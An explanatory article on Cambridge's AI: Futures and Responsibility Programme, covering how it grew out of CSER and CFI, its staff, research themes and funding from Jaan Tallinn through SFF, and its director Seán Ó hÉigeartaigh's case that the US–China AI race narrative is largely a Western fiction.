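# Cambridge's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme (AI:FAR): founding, structure and staff

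## What is AI:FAR, and how did it come out of two Cambridge centres?

The AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme (AI:FAR) is a University of Cambridge research programme on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence and how governments, companies and others might steer them. Two Cambridge research centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), run it together. *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile of the programme's director from the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), describes the programme's subject more narrowly as the global risks and governance of advanced AI.

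AI:FAR states three aims. "Understanding impacts" means asking how developments in AI might change society in extreme or long-lasting ways. "Developing interventions" means working out how people can steer those changes in a good direction and reduce the risks. "Implementing policies" means trying to get partners in government, industry, universities and civil society to act on the researchers' recommendations.

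Nobody knows how AI will develop, so it is hard to say which interventions will help. AI:FAR therefore looks for measures that would do good across a wide range of possible futures. For example, its *Recommendations* says that states with nuclear weapons should keep machine learning and autonomy out of their nuclear weapons systems, by agreement or unilaterally. It also says that AI researchers should consider possible misuse when deciding what to study and publish. Neither recommendation depends much on a forecast of how capable AI will be in twenty years.

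### The two parent centres

CSER is the older of the two centres. Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, founded it in 2012 with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They wanted it to study threats to human survival from present and future technology. Tallinn was also the source of a 2024 grant to AI:FAR, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI*.

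An existential risk is usually understood as one that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. CSER describes its subject slightly more broadly, as risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. That would include a collapse from which people recovered after some centuries, which the usual definition arguably excludes.

AI has only ever been part of CSER's work. CSER (2020) listed four research areas: biological catastrophes, extreme risks and the global environment, AI, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. In the few months that report covers, CSER's researchers published on AI safety, whether Cambridge should sell its fossil fuel investments, new issues in bioengineering, and the fragility of the world's food supply.

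CFI grew out of CSER. On 3 December 2015 Cambridge announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, would give £10 million (about $15 million at the time) over ten years for a new centre on the future of AI. CSER staff had developed the proposal with Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now directs AI:FAR, worked on the proposal as CSER's executive director. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER described the new centre as "a stand-alone centre" that would collaborate extensively with CSER.

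Price became director of the new centre as well, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Three other universities joined, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in charge at Oxford and the AI researchers Murray Shanahan and Stuart Russell in charge at Imperial College London and Berkeley, respectively. The partners expected the money to pay for about ten postdoctoral posts. University of Cambridge (2016) lists Stephen Hawking as a speaker at the launch on 19 October 2016.

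*$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) gives the clearest early account of how the two centres would differ. CFI would focus mainly on the safe and beneficial development of AI over the long term, but its remit would be broader than CSER's concern with catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). It would also address nearer-term problems, such as weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

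CFI's research did broaden. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price counted ten projects after the launch. Some were technical, such as those on how to align AI reliably with human values or make machine learning systems fair and interpretable. Others were in the humanities and social sciences, including one on AI and democracy and one on the stories people tell about AI. The list in *About the project*, from LCFI (the centre's other abbreviation), is longer and includes algorithmic transparency, consciousness, feminist AI and the natural environment.

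Roughly, CSER studies all kinds of global risk and CFI studies all kinds of questions about AI, so both cover the risks that AI might pose to the whole world. The two centres' work has overlapped from the start, because people from CSER helped write CFI's proposal, which made long-term AI safety central. AI:FAR works in this overlap. This account of its purpose is an inference, since neither centre seems to have published a rationale for the joint programme, but the way the staff worked supports it.

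Jess Whittlestone, for example, took a postdoctoral post in AI policy at CFI in 2018. In 2020 CSER welcomed her "from our sister centre" as a senior research associate, and in CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021) she said that she had worked across both centres since 2018. John Burden, a computer scientist, joined CSER in 2020 for a project on the risks of different kinds of general AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, funded the project, and CFI's *Safety, security and risk* lists it as part of AI:FAR.

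Many publications also belong to both AI:FAR and one of its parent centres, so anyone measuring the programme's output will run into double counting. For example, *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, advised a House of Lords committee on extreme risks on behalf of CSER. The byline names only CSER, but CFI lists the submission among AI:FAR's policy work.

### When AI:FAR began

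AI:FAR probably took shape in late 2020, and it definitely existed under that name by 6 April 2021. Neither CSER nor CFI appears to have announced its founding, so the late-2020 date rests on indirect evidence.

The earliest firmly dated use of the name found so far is in Whittlestone's interview with CSER, where her contact details include the website of the "AI:Futures and Responsibility group". The word "group" may mean that the programme was still fairly informal, or it may not be significant.

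The evidence for late 2020 comes from the programme's own website. The "recent work" section of AI:FAR's *Research themes* consists almost entirely of papers, workshops and discussions from 2020. The file names of its three screenshots are dated 20 November 2020, with times within ten minutes of each other, so somebody was probably putting the section together that Friday afternoon. The section also mentions a forthcoming article by Alexa Hagerty, an AI:FAR researcher, on inequality and the use of AI against Covid-19. On 16 March 2021 CSER listed press coverage of what looks like the finished article. If it is the same one, the passage predates that listing.

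The date in the file name is decent evidence of the web page's age, but weaker evidence of the programme's. It shows when someone captured the image, and the page may have gone online weeks later. The group could also have worked together for a year before it had a website.

CSER's news items from 27 October to 16 December 2020 do not mention a launch of AI:FAR, and neither do those from 25 February to 13 April 2021. CSER may have announced one in the ten weeks between. CSER's (2020) summary of its activities from May to September 2020 does not mention AI:FAR either, but this is weak evidence that the programme did not yet exist, because CSER did not organise these summaries by programme. The name is also missing from its summaries for May to September 2021 (CSER, 2022) and September to December 2021, although both describe work on AI and the name was certainly in use by then.

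Some of CFI's pages suggest an earlier start. CFI's account of AI:FAR's work on safety and security includes a widely known 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. It also describes Haydn Belfield as "AI:FAR's" when he spoke at a United Nations town hall meeting on AI governance in connection with a 2019 proposal. Read literally, that would put the founding in 2019 or before. More likely, someone compiled the list in about 2021 and applied the current label to older work by the same people. The newest items on the page are from that year, and a companion page, *Governance, ethics and responsible innovation*, still lists papers as "forthcoming, 2021".

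Two staff biographies are consistent with AI:FAR starting around the end of 2020, though neither proves it. According to CSaP, Ó hÉigeartaigh led CSER's major research projects from 2015 to 2020, so his duties changed at about that time. Whittlestone's listed years at CFI end in 2021, and the biography accompanying a video by Park, Whittlestone and colleagues lists her as a former deputy director of AI:FAR. If those dates are right, the programme had at least two levels of leadership within a year or so of the screenshots.

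It is unknown who made the decision or whether a particular grant prompted it. Most of the people and several of the projects were in place before the name first appeared. CSER had recruited Burden by February 2020, and Whittlestone had worked at CFI since 2018. Most plausibly, researchers at the two centres who already worked together simply adopted a common name and a website.

### The change of focus

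In its first years, AI:FAR mostly studied the use of AI in particular settings. In 2020 its researchers wrote about how to keep the use of AI against Covid-19 ethical when a crisis leaves little time for checks. Belfield and two colleagues warned Parliament about armed forces buying AI systems before the systems are safe and secure. CSER's report for mid-2020 describes a survey of 72 scientists about AI in staple-crop supply chains. The researchers found that AI would be most desirable in the vulnerable parts of supply chains in developing countries, where the scope for introducing it was likely to be limited.

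The agenda also included longer-term dangers, but in its description of the safety strand, from about 2021, CFI placed many of AI's most transformative effects "decades in the future". The nearer risks it named involved synthetic media, manipulation, information security, military use and critical processes such as farming.

AI:FAR now describes its main subject as powerful general-purpose AI: what effects such systems have, how people can evaluate and govern them, and who is building them. General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can handle many different kinds of task, whereas an older system might only have sorted medical scans or predicted crop yields. The description is undated, but it appears above a list of "recent" work from 2020, which suggests that someone revised the introduction later without updating the rest.

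The programme does not explain the change there, but the change bears on some of its earlier advice. In its recommendations, AI:FAR argued that strengthening the regulators of particular domains was likely to work better, at that point, than setting up a new international organisation for AI, because AI techniques and applications varied so widely. That is a good reason if AI is a collection of separate tools, each of which a different regulator already partly understands. It is a weaker reason when a handful of companies build models that hospitals, banks and armies all use, because a flaw in one model can then affect every sector, and the developer is an obvious place to deal with it. Domain regulators are still useful, since a hospital still has to decide what to do with the model, but this shared use makes the developers worth studying in their own right.

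The shift was also more gradual than it looks from the two descriptions. Burden came to CSER in 2020 to work on evaluating the capability and generality of AI systems, which is close to the programme's current evaluation work. The same year, Ó hÉigeartaigh co-organised a workshop on measuring progress in AI, where a paper by Whittlestone and Carla Zoe Cremer on warning signs of transformative progress won best paper. In an interview in spring 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Whittlestone told CSER that she was mapping how AI could contribute to extreme risks without reaching superintelligence. She was also looking at how generative models, which produce text or images, might become real products over the next five to ten years.

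## How is the programme organised, and who pays for it?

AI:FAR has its own director and website, but it probably has no employees of its own. Its researchers hold posts at CFI or CSER and do AI:FAR's work as part of those posts.

The clearest evidence for this is an undated CSER job advertisement, *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*, which probably appeared in about 2022. CSER sought postdoctoral researchers for "the AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) team", which it said included people from its "sister centre", CFI. The recruits would also take part in CSER's wider activities. Candidates needed a PhD in a subject such as law, economics or machine learning, or equivalent research experience in policy, industry or a charity.

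Job titles fit the same pattern. The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which now houses both centres, lists Shahar Avin as "Assistant Research Professor, CSER" under *Academic staff*. CFI names fourteen people under *AI: Futures and responsibility*, mostly with titles such as "Senior Research Fellow". It lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as both associate director of CFI for research strategy and "Programme Director". John Burden and the philosopher Henry Shevlin are each a "Programme Co-Director", but CFI does not specify the programme, so it is unclear whether they help run AI:FAR.

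People can apparently change centres without leaving the programme. An older CSER staff list includes Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden among its alumni, but gives Ó hÉigeartaigh's current title as director of AI:FAR. Both are now on CFI's list. Haydn Belfield is on both lists, as an academic project manager at CSER and a research fellow at CFI. The lists may be from different years, so he may have held the two posts together or moved from one to the other.

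None of this is proof, because nobody has published the contracts. The University of Cambridge is presumably the legal employer in every case. But the arrangement makes AI:FAR's size hard to judge. CFI's list includes Jess Whittlestone, who left in 2021, and omits Avin, who co-wrote several papers that AI:FAR presents as its own.

### The parent centres and their institute

ITH has three research centres. The third, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, has no documented part in AI:FAR. ITH's *People* page had 53 entries in May 2026, including administrators and researchers. The centres share some administration. Clare Arnstein, for example, appears on CSER's older staff list as both the centre's co-ordinator and the institute's deputy manager.

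In May 2026 Sonja Amadae was director of CSER, while CFI had Rachel Adams as executive director and Stephen Cave as academic director. When CSER compiled the older list, Matthew Connelly was its director and Amadae was a research affiliate. An undated ITH notice announcing Adams's appointment describes her as the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive approaches to governing AI. Cave also co-directs ITH with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing.

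CFI also lists Cave, one of its two heads, among AI:FAR's people. It is unclear whether Ó hÉigeartaigh answers to CFI alone or to both centres. AI:FAR describes itself as a collaboration between the two, while CFI presents it as one of its own research programmes. Both descriptions can be true, but they don't show who would decide the programme's direction if the centres disagreed.

### Research themes

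CFI divides AI:FAR's research into three themes. One, "Futures and foresight", covers where AI is heading and which possibilities could soon become urgent. CFI argues that a technology can spread quickly once it passes a threshold. Voice recognition and machine translation, for instance, were novelties until they became accurate enough for everyday use, and then they had broad economic effects. A government that starts thinking only once a technology passes the threshold has little time left, so scenarios are worth studying early.

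CFI's "Governance, ethics and responsible innovation" covers the principles and practices behind developing and using AI, national and international rules, and building a co-operative global community. "Safety, security and risk" covers present dangers and ones that may appear only when people use more powerful systems in more parts of society.

The three themes overlap a good deal, and AI:FAR says its work falls where they intersect. A study of how armed forces might misuse a future AI system, for example, would belong to all three. The themes are better understood as subject labels than as separate teams, and CFI does not name a leader for any of them.

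The Global Politics of AI project is more distinct, since it has named leaders. Belfield and Kerry McInerney, a senior research fellow at CFI, co-chair it. They study the geopolitics of AI and what its development and use mean for international political systems. The project belongs to both AI:FAR and another CFI programme, AI: Narratives and Justice. This links AI:FAR to CFI's humanities research, much of which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

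### Known funding

AI:FAR does not appear to have published a budget. The only known grant to the programme by name is $280,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2024, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF organises groups of evaluators who advise donors, chiefly Tallinn, on which grants to make. AI:FAR appears once in SFF's list of recommended grants, which runs from 2019 to 2026.

Other grants went to CSER or to individual researchers. Some of this money may have helped AI:FAR, but the 2019 grants almost certainly came before it existed.

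| Year | Source | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SFF's own fund | CSER, two grants | $90,000 in total |
| 2020 | Tallinn, through SFF | Collaboration between CSER and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that assists university researchers | $20,000 |
| 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | CSER | $145,000 |
| 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | The same collaboration | $37,000 |
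| 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | Research assistant for Whittlestone and Avin at CSER | $6,917 |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | AI:FAR | $280,000 |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | Belfield, to top up a scholarship | $16,000 |

The smallest of these grants, listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), was for work on how lessons from Covid-19 could help the world prevent other catastrophes. Tallinn also donated to that fund, and in the first half of 2021 SFF recommended that he give it $675,000. The Future of Life Institute paid for Burden's project, and Nesta, a British innovation charity, paid for Alexa Hagerty's project on how people see emotion recognition technology.

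Most of AI:FAR's money must have come from sources other than the $280,000, which was worth roughly £220,000 at late-2024 exchange rates. That might cover one postdoctoral researcher's pay and employment costs for about four years, and AI:FAR has had several researchers at a time since about 2020.

Some of the funding probably came with the researchers. CFI lists Beryl Pong under AI:FAR as a "UKRI Future Leaders Fellow", meaning she won a fellowship from Britain's public research funder. Audrey Borowski, an associate fellow, has a Leverhulme Trust fellowship at another Cambridge unit, according to the University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*. That list also includes two grants to CSER researchers, one on disease outbreaks and one on lethal humidity, but none for AI:FAR. The university describes the list as only a sample, so AI:FAR may have grants that it omits.

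CFI's founding grant from the Leverhulme Trust may have been AI:FAR's most important source of funding. If CFI paid Whittlestone and others from it, the trust has indirectly been one of the programme's main funders, but neither centre has published figures that would confirm this. The grant's ten-year term should have ended between late 2025 and late 2026, depending on whether it ran from the announcement or from CFI's launch. CFI was still operating under its two directors in May 2026, but there appears to be no public information on what, if anything, has replaced the grant.

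AI:FAR may well have other donors. SFF's list covers only grants that SFF recommended, and a private gift to the university might never be listed publicly. AI:FAR has not disclosed how it spent Tallinn's grant or how the two centres divide the programme's costs.

### How SFF arrived at $280,000

SFF calls its method the "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process". In 2024, twelve evaluators, called recommenders, considered applications for Tallinn's money. Each estimated how much good every additional dollar to an applicant would do. For example, the first $50,000 might keep a small research group going, while a fifth $50,000 might add little.

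According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), software then goes through the recommenders in turn, allocating money from each to the applicants for whom that recommender most values additional funding. The recommenders discuss the results, revise their estimates and finalise them. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender, and in 2024 he could also adjust the final amounts.

SFF says it designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about. An applicant that all the recommenders think is fairly good can therefore lose to one that only one of them thinks is outstanding. SFF warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

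The 2024 round had three tracks. Six recommenders sat on the Main Track, three on the Fairness Track and three on the Freedom Track. SFF also created an artificial thirteenth recommender, the "synthetic mean", by averaging the estimates of all twelve people with equal weight. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), AI:FAR's money came from these sources:

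| Source of the recommendation | For AI:FAR | Total for all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $0 | $11.78 million |
| Freedom Track | $0 | $3.29 million |
| Fairness Track | $233,000 | $2.26 million |
| Synthetic mean | $47,000 | $1.69 million |

AI:FAR got about a tenth of the Fairness Track's money, the sixth-largest share of fourteen. At least one of the three people on that track must have rated it highly, but SFF named only Irene Solaiman, so outsiders cannot tell who did.

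AI:FAR had already received a "Speculation Grant" of $20,000, a small early payment that guarantees an applicant's eligibility, as SFF explains in its 2026 rules. In 2024 this grant qualified AI:FAR for evaluation on all three tracks, so the Main and Freedom recommenders could have given it money but gave none. They preferred to spend their limited funds on other applicants, though they may still have thought AI:FAR worth supporting.

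The $47,000 could reflect either mild approval from many recommenders or approval from the Fairness Track strong enough to lift the average of all twelve. The track's name is also a poor guide to the work, because the grant was for "general support", not a project on fairness.

In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also estimated that the University of Cambridge would have received $80,000 more if the round had had an extra $5 million, and $140,000 more with an extra $10 million. These figures must refer to AI:FAR, which was the only Cambridge recipient in the round. Some recommenders evidently thought that the programme could make good use of more money than it got. SFF did not publish how much AI:FAR had asked for.

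The $280,000 was a recommendation, and SFF warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons, though there is no sign that this one did. The total includes the $20,000 early payment, because SFF deducts early payments from the final amount when they are smaller than it.

### Independence from its main known donor

Tallinn co-founded CSER and was on its advisory board when the centre compiled its older staff list. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and Ó hÉigeartaigh often comments on Anthropic in public. A researcher might soften criticism of a company that a donor has a stake in, even if the donor never asks them to.

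Ó hÉigeartaigh published a critical essay in 2024 and has regularly criticised Anthropic and its competitors since. He says he saw no evidence afterwards that this had affected the willingness of the main AI safety funders, including Coefficient Giving, to support him.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's testimony is useful because he would be among the first to notice if a funder suddenly became unfriendly, but it is one person's impression. Funders often reject applications without giving a full reason, so an applicant may never learn that criticism counted against them. He is also a senior figure with a long record in the field, so his experience is weak evidence about the position of a junior researcher on a one-year contract. It also wouldn't show whether other people had held back from criticism.

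Tallinn's other grants are probably better evidence. SFF's 2026 list includes about $1 million from him for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems and so opposes Anthropic's central business. In 2025 he gave $371,000 to AI Lab Watch, which assessed how seriously AI companies take safety. Someone trying to protect an investment in Anthropic would be unlikely to fund these groups.

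The year after AI:FAR's grant, Ó hÉigeartaigh helped advise on Tallinn's giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names him as one of six Main Track recommenders, in a round that recommended $34.33 million in total. His criticism of Anthropic had evidently not excluded him from the role. AI:FAR received nothing in that round or the next, but SFF does not disclose whether the programme applied, so this is not evidence that it was penalised for his criticism.

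The 2025 appointment shows how close the programme's director and its main known donor are. The more plausible risk is therefore that they share assumptions, for example about how much attention extreme risks from AI deserve, and that the money goes to people who already hold them. SFF's recommenders are only a partial safeguard, since some come from the same circle and Tallinn decides how much weight each gets. How much this matters depends on Tallinn's share of AI:FAR's income. If he provides a twentieth, the programme could easily do without him, but if he provides half, losing it would probably lead to job cuts.

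## Who is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and what does he argue for?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, AI:FAR's director, has a PhD in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin, but since 2011 he has mostly set up and run research programmes on the risks of new technology. He also advises governments and international bodies. His most distinctive argument is that the "AI race" between the United States and China is largely a story that people in the West tell, and that believing it makes AI more dangerous.

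### From Oxford to AI:FAR

Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology from 2011 to 2014, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. But the hosts of the London Futurists podcast, who interviewed him about human extinction, say he managed research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risks. Nick Bostrom directed both the programme and the institute, so these are probably two descriptions of much the same job. While at Oxford, Ó hÉigeartaigh also set up a partnership with the insurer Amlin to model catastrophic risks.

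He then became CSER's founding executive director. CSaP dates his work on establishing the centre to 2013–2015, so he seems to have worked for Oxford and Cambridge at the same time for about a year. In comments on LessWrong, an online forum where he posts as Sean_o_h, he explained that CSER's first postdoctoral researcher did not arrive until autumn 2015 and most of the others came in mid-2016. Getting CFI running then took up much of his time in 2016 and 2017.

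In the same comments, he said that when recruiting he approached centres specialising in subjects such as forecasting, security and biosecurity, as well as people already worried about existential risk. He thought that everyone CSER hired in one early round was new to the field. He expected that spreading concern about existential risk across many disciplines and places would eventually matter more than enlarging "dedicated thought bubbles at e.g. Oxford".

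He probably began moving from running CSER to running AI:FAR in about 2020. He was still CSER's executive director when he gave an interview for Vision's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and he stopped leading the centre's major research projects at about the time AI:FAR was forming. But he returned as CSER's acting director from 2021 to 2023, so he probably ran both for about two years. Neither centre appears to have published when he took over AI:FAR.

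In 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity still lists both his CFI posts, but he is now only a research affiliate at CSER. The website of a Singapore AI conference held in April 2025 wrongly lists him as "Director" of CSER, though the biography below correctly describes him as director of AI:FAR (SCAI, 2025).

### The race as a fiction

American politicians of both parties describe AI as a contest with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators from a hearing in May 2025. The Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people.

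Ó hÉigeartaigh has criticised this way of thinking since at least 2018, when he and Stephen Cave wrote about the dangers of both an AI race and talk of one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites their work in arguing that a race, whether real or only a narrative, makes safety precautions and co-operation less likely. A government that wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it may still cut its safety checks.

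He went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage, apparently from that paper, that gives the core of his argument. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, he argues, but the stronger versions of the story of a US–China race for global dominance come almost entirely from the West and do not match how people in China talk about AI or develop it. He sees a real race to AGI, but mainly between American companies. The story of a Chinese rival helps those companies, in his view, because it justifies pursuing progress regardless of the consequences and adopting policies that put their interests ahead of everyone else's.

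The "stronger forms" that Ó hÉigeartaigh argues against combine three beliefs that became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI is imminent, that it will arrive suddenly, and that whichever country gets it first will permanently dominate the others. If all three are true, coming second is worth almost nothing, and nearly any risk is worth taking to avoid it. Nobody disputes the weaker claim that Chinese and American companies compete.

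Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examined the evidence in a 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*. One of the co-authors drew on it for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which gives several reasons to doubt that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI:

- China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI plan, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is about getting industries to use AI, with the economy and an ageing population as the main worries.
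- The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does mention general AI, but only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it.
- The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would need.
- Chinese developers spend far less. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in all, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

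The computing evidence is the best of these. A government could pursue AGI in secret and leave it out of its published plans, but it would struggle to hide the movement of most of the country's advanced chips. The spending gap is harder to interpret, because American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and low spending may partly reflect those limits rather than a lack of ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are aiming for AGI. The evidence therefore counts strongly against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it does not rule out that someone in China is trying to win a race to AGI.

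The co-authors also looked at who spreads the story. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal.

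These examples show that companies had a reason to promote the idea of a race whether or not there was one. A claim can be true even if it profits the company making it, so the examples can't settle whether the race exists.

### The case for speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for the other side in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was close and would be militarily decisive, and that the Chinese Communist Party would "[wake] up to AGI" once it understood this. He concluded that the survival of the free world was at stake and that the United States should spend a trillion dollars on computing and electricity to stay ahead. He added that a large lead would help safety, because the leader could use some of it to slow down and fix problems.

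This argument is stronger than the claim that China is already racing, because it holds up against most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence. A five-year plan from before the awakening is weak evidence of what Beijing would do after it. Aschenbrenner has since started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He therefore profits if people accept his conclusion, but that doesn't refute his argument any more than it refutes OpenAI's.

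Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of an AI race between the US and China could be self-fulfilling. If American leaders announce that they are racing for dominance, Chinese leaders have a reason to race as well. A little evidence already supports this. The first line of the American AI Action Plan, released during the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance". One Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote about the mood among Chinese experts, and it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing changed a policy.

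Aschenbrenner and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree about what would cause China to race. Aschenbrenner expected the technology itself to do it, in which case American restraint would only give away the lead. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks American behaviour makes a large difference, so restraint might prevent the race. Evidence about China's current plans cannot settle the disagreement, because both views are consistent with China not yet racing.

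Aschenbrenner's point about using a lead for safety looks weaker if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the companies. If the leading American laboratory were two years ahead of China but only two months ahead of an American rival, it couldn't pause for a year without falling behind that rival. The country's lead over China would therefore do very little for safety unless the government made all the companies slow down together.

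The debate continued in the autumn of 2026. That September, Donald Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but argue against racing. They cite *When the Chips Are Down* and agree that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but their case depends less on that point. They argue that the United States might lose, that fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war, and that either country might lose control of what it built.

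### What he would do instead

In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it would be reckless not to take seriously AI companies' predictions that they would soon build AGI. Aschenbrenner also takes that prospect seriously. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the most direct route to losing control of AGI is for the leading countries to race while neglecting safety.

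He wrote the commentary after the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, which disappointed him. The British government had started the series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 to build agreement on the dangers of the most advanced AI. In Paris, the organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room, while companies' safety frameworks and emerging security threats came up only at events in nearby hotels. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted he, like many others, had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing.

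He advised against reviving the old agenda at the next summit, in India. Combining extreme risks with economic growth, inclusion and present-day harms would probably set the advocates of each issue against one another and produce weak agreements on all of them. He wanted separate talks on safety and security, limited to the most advanced models. A narrow agenda would also be easier for the United States to accept, because it would not require broad regulation of how everyone uses AI.

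Co-operation with China could then begin with defending against criminals and terrorists. China, the United States and Britain all have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any criminal group, so each loses if such a group gets hold of a powerful model. They could share methods for securing models against theft and misuse while still competing in other ways, and those methods might later become global standards. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that Singapore could act as a go-between, as it had on cybersecurity.

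The proposal is modest enough to be plausible, but it leaves the hardest problem, the speed of development, for later. He says that speed could lead to a loss of control, and governments can agree to keep models away from criminals without agreeing to build them more slowly. He hoped early agreements would be "stepping stones", and thought a serious international incident might make governments more willing to go further.

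### Criticism of Anthropic

Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who is more worried about AI safety than most advocates of beating China. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. Under this strategy, allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to advanced chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a militarily superior alliance.

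Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that year on CFI's blog with "Reflections on Machines of Loving Grace", the critical essay he later mentioned when discussing his funders. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that his race paper also "goes against aspects of Anthropic's stance on China", a stance he believes underlies many of the company's other positions. He thought the paper had influenced policymakers, though he didn't name any.

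This conflicts with the entente strategy, which is to outpace China and then make it choose between political conversion and military inferiority. Denying China chips is defensive if China would otherwise seize a decisive lead. But if China is mainly trying to get its factories and hospitals to use AI, the strategy gives it a strong reason to start racing.

His criticisms in 2026 were more about Anthropic's own conduct. He gave three posts on X as examples, which he said were about the company's safety evaluations, its "walking back RSP commitments" and a memo he calls the "gullible bunch memo". The posts' ID numbers, which encode the time of posting, correspond to 5 February, 26 February and 5 March 2026.

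The RSP, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. That February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). This bears directly on the argument about racing, because a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do is one of the few ways a company can leave a race on its own. But keeping that promise hurts the company most when competitors carry on.

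### International work, and who turns up

Ó hÉigeartaigh sits on an AI working group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. He has also served on the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, where he helped steer a group on AI and pandemics that reported to the partnership's Montreal summit in November 2020. He has advised the United Nations and British ministers on AI policy.

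His work with China is unusual for a Western researcher in this field. He co-chairs the International AI Governance Programme of the World AI Conference, the Shanghai event where the participant complained about the Action Plan, and leads several projects with Chinese research leaders. This gives him better access to Chinese opinion than most people who write about the race, but the access is selective, because Chinese experts who join an international governance programme are likely to be keener on co-operation than the officials who decide on military AI.

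He has also helped write technical guidance. After a meeting in The Hague, he reported that he, Huw Price and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute had been among those who worked on a section about long-term AI safety for the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards.

Drawing on this experience, he complains in his forum comments that large companies employ people whose whole job is to sit on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and make sure that the eventual standards suit the company. Independent experts attend when they can, between research, teaching, management and fundraising. He says he keeps meeting the same academics and campaigners, "all of us exhausted". The difference matters most between meetings, when someone has to draft the proposals for the next one.

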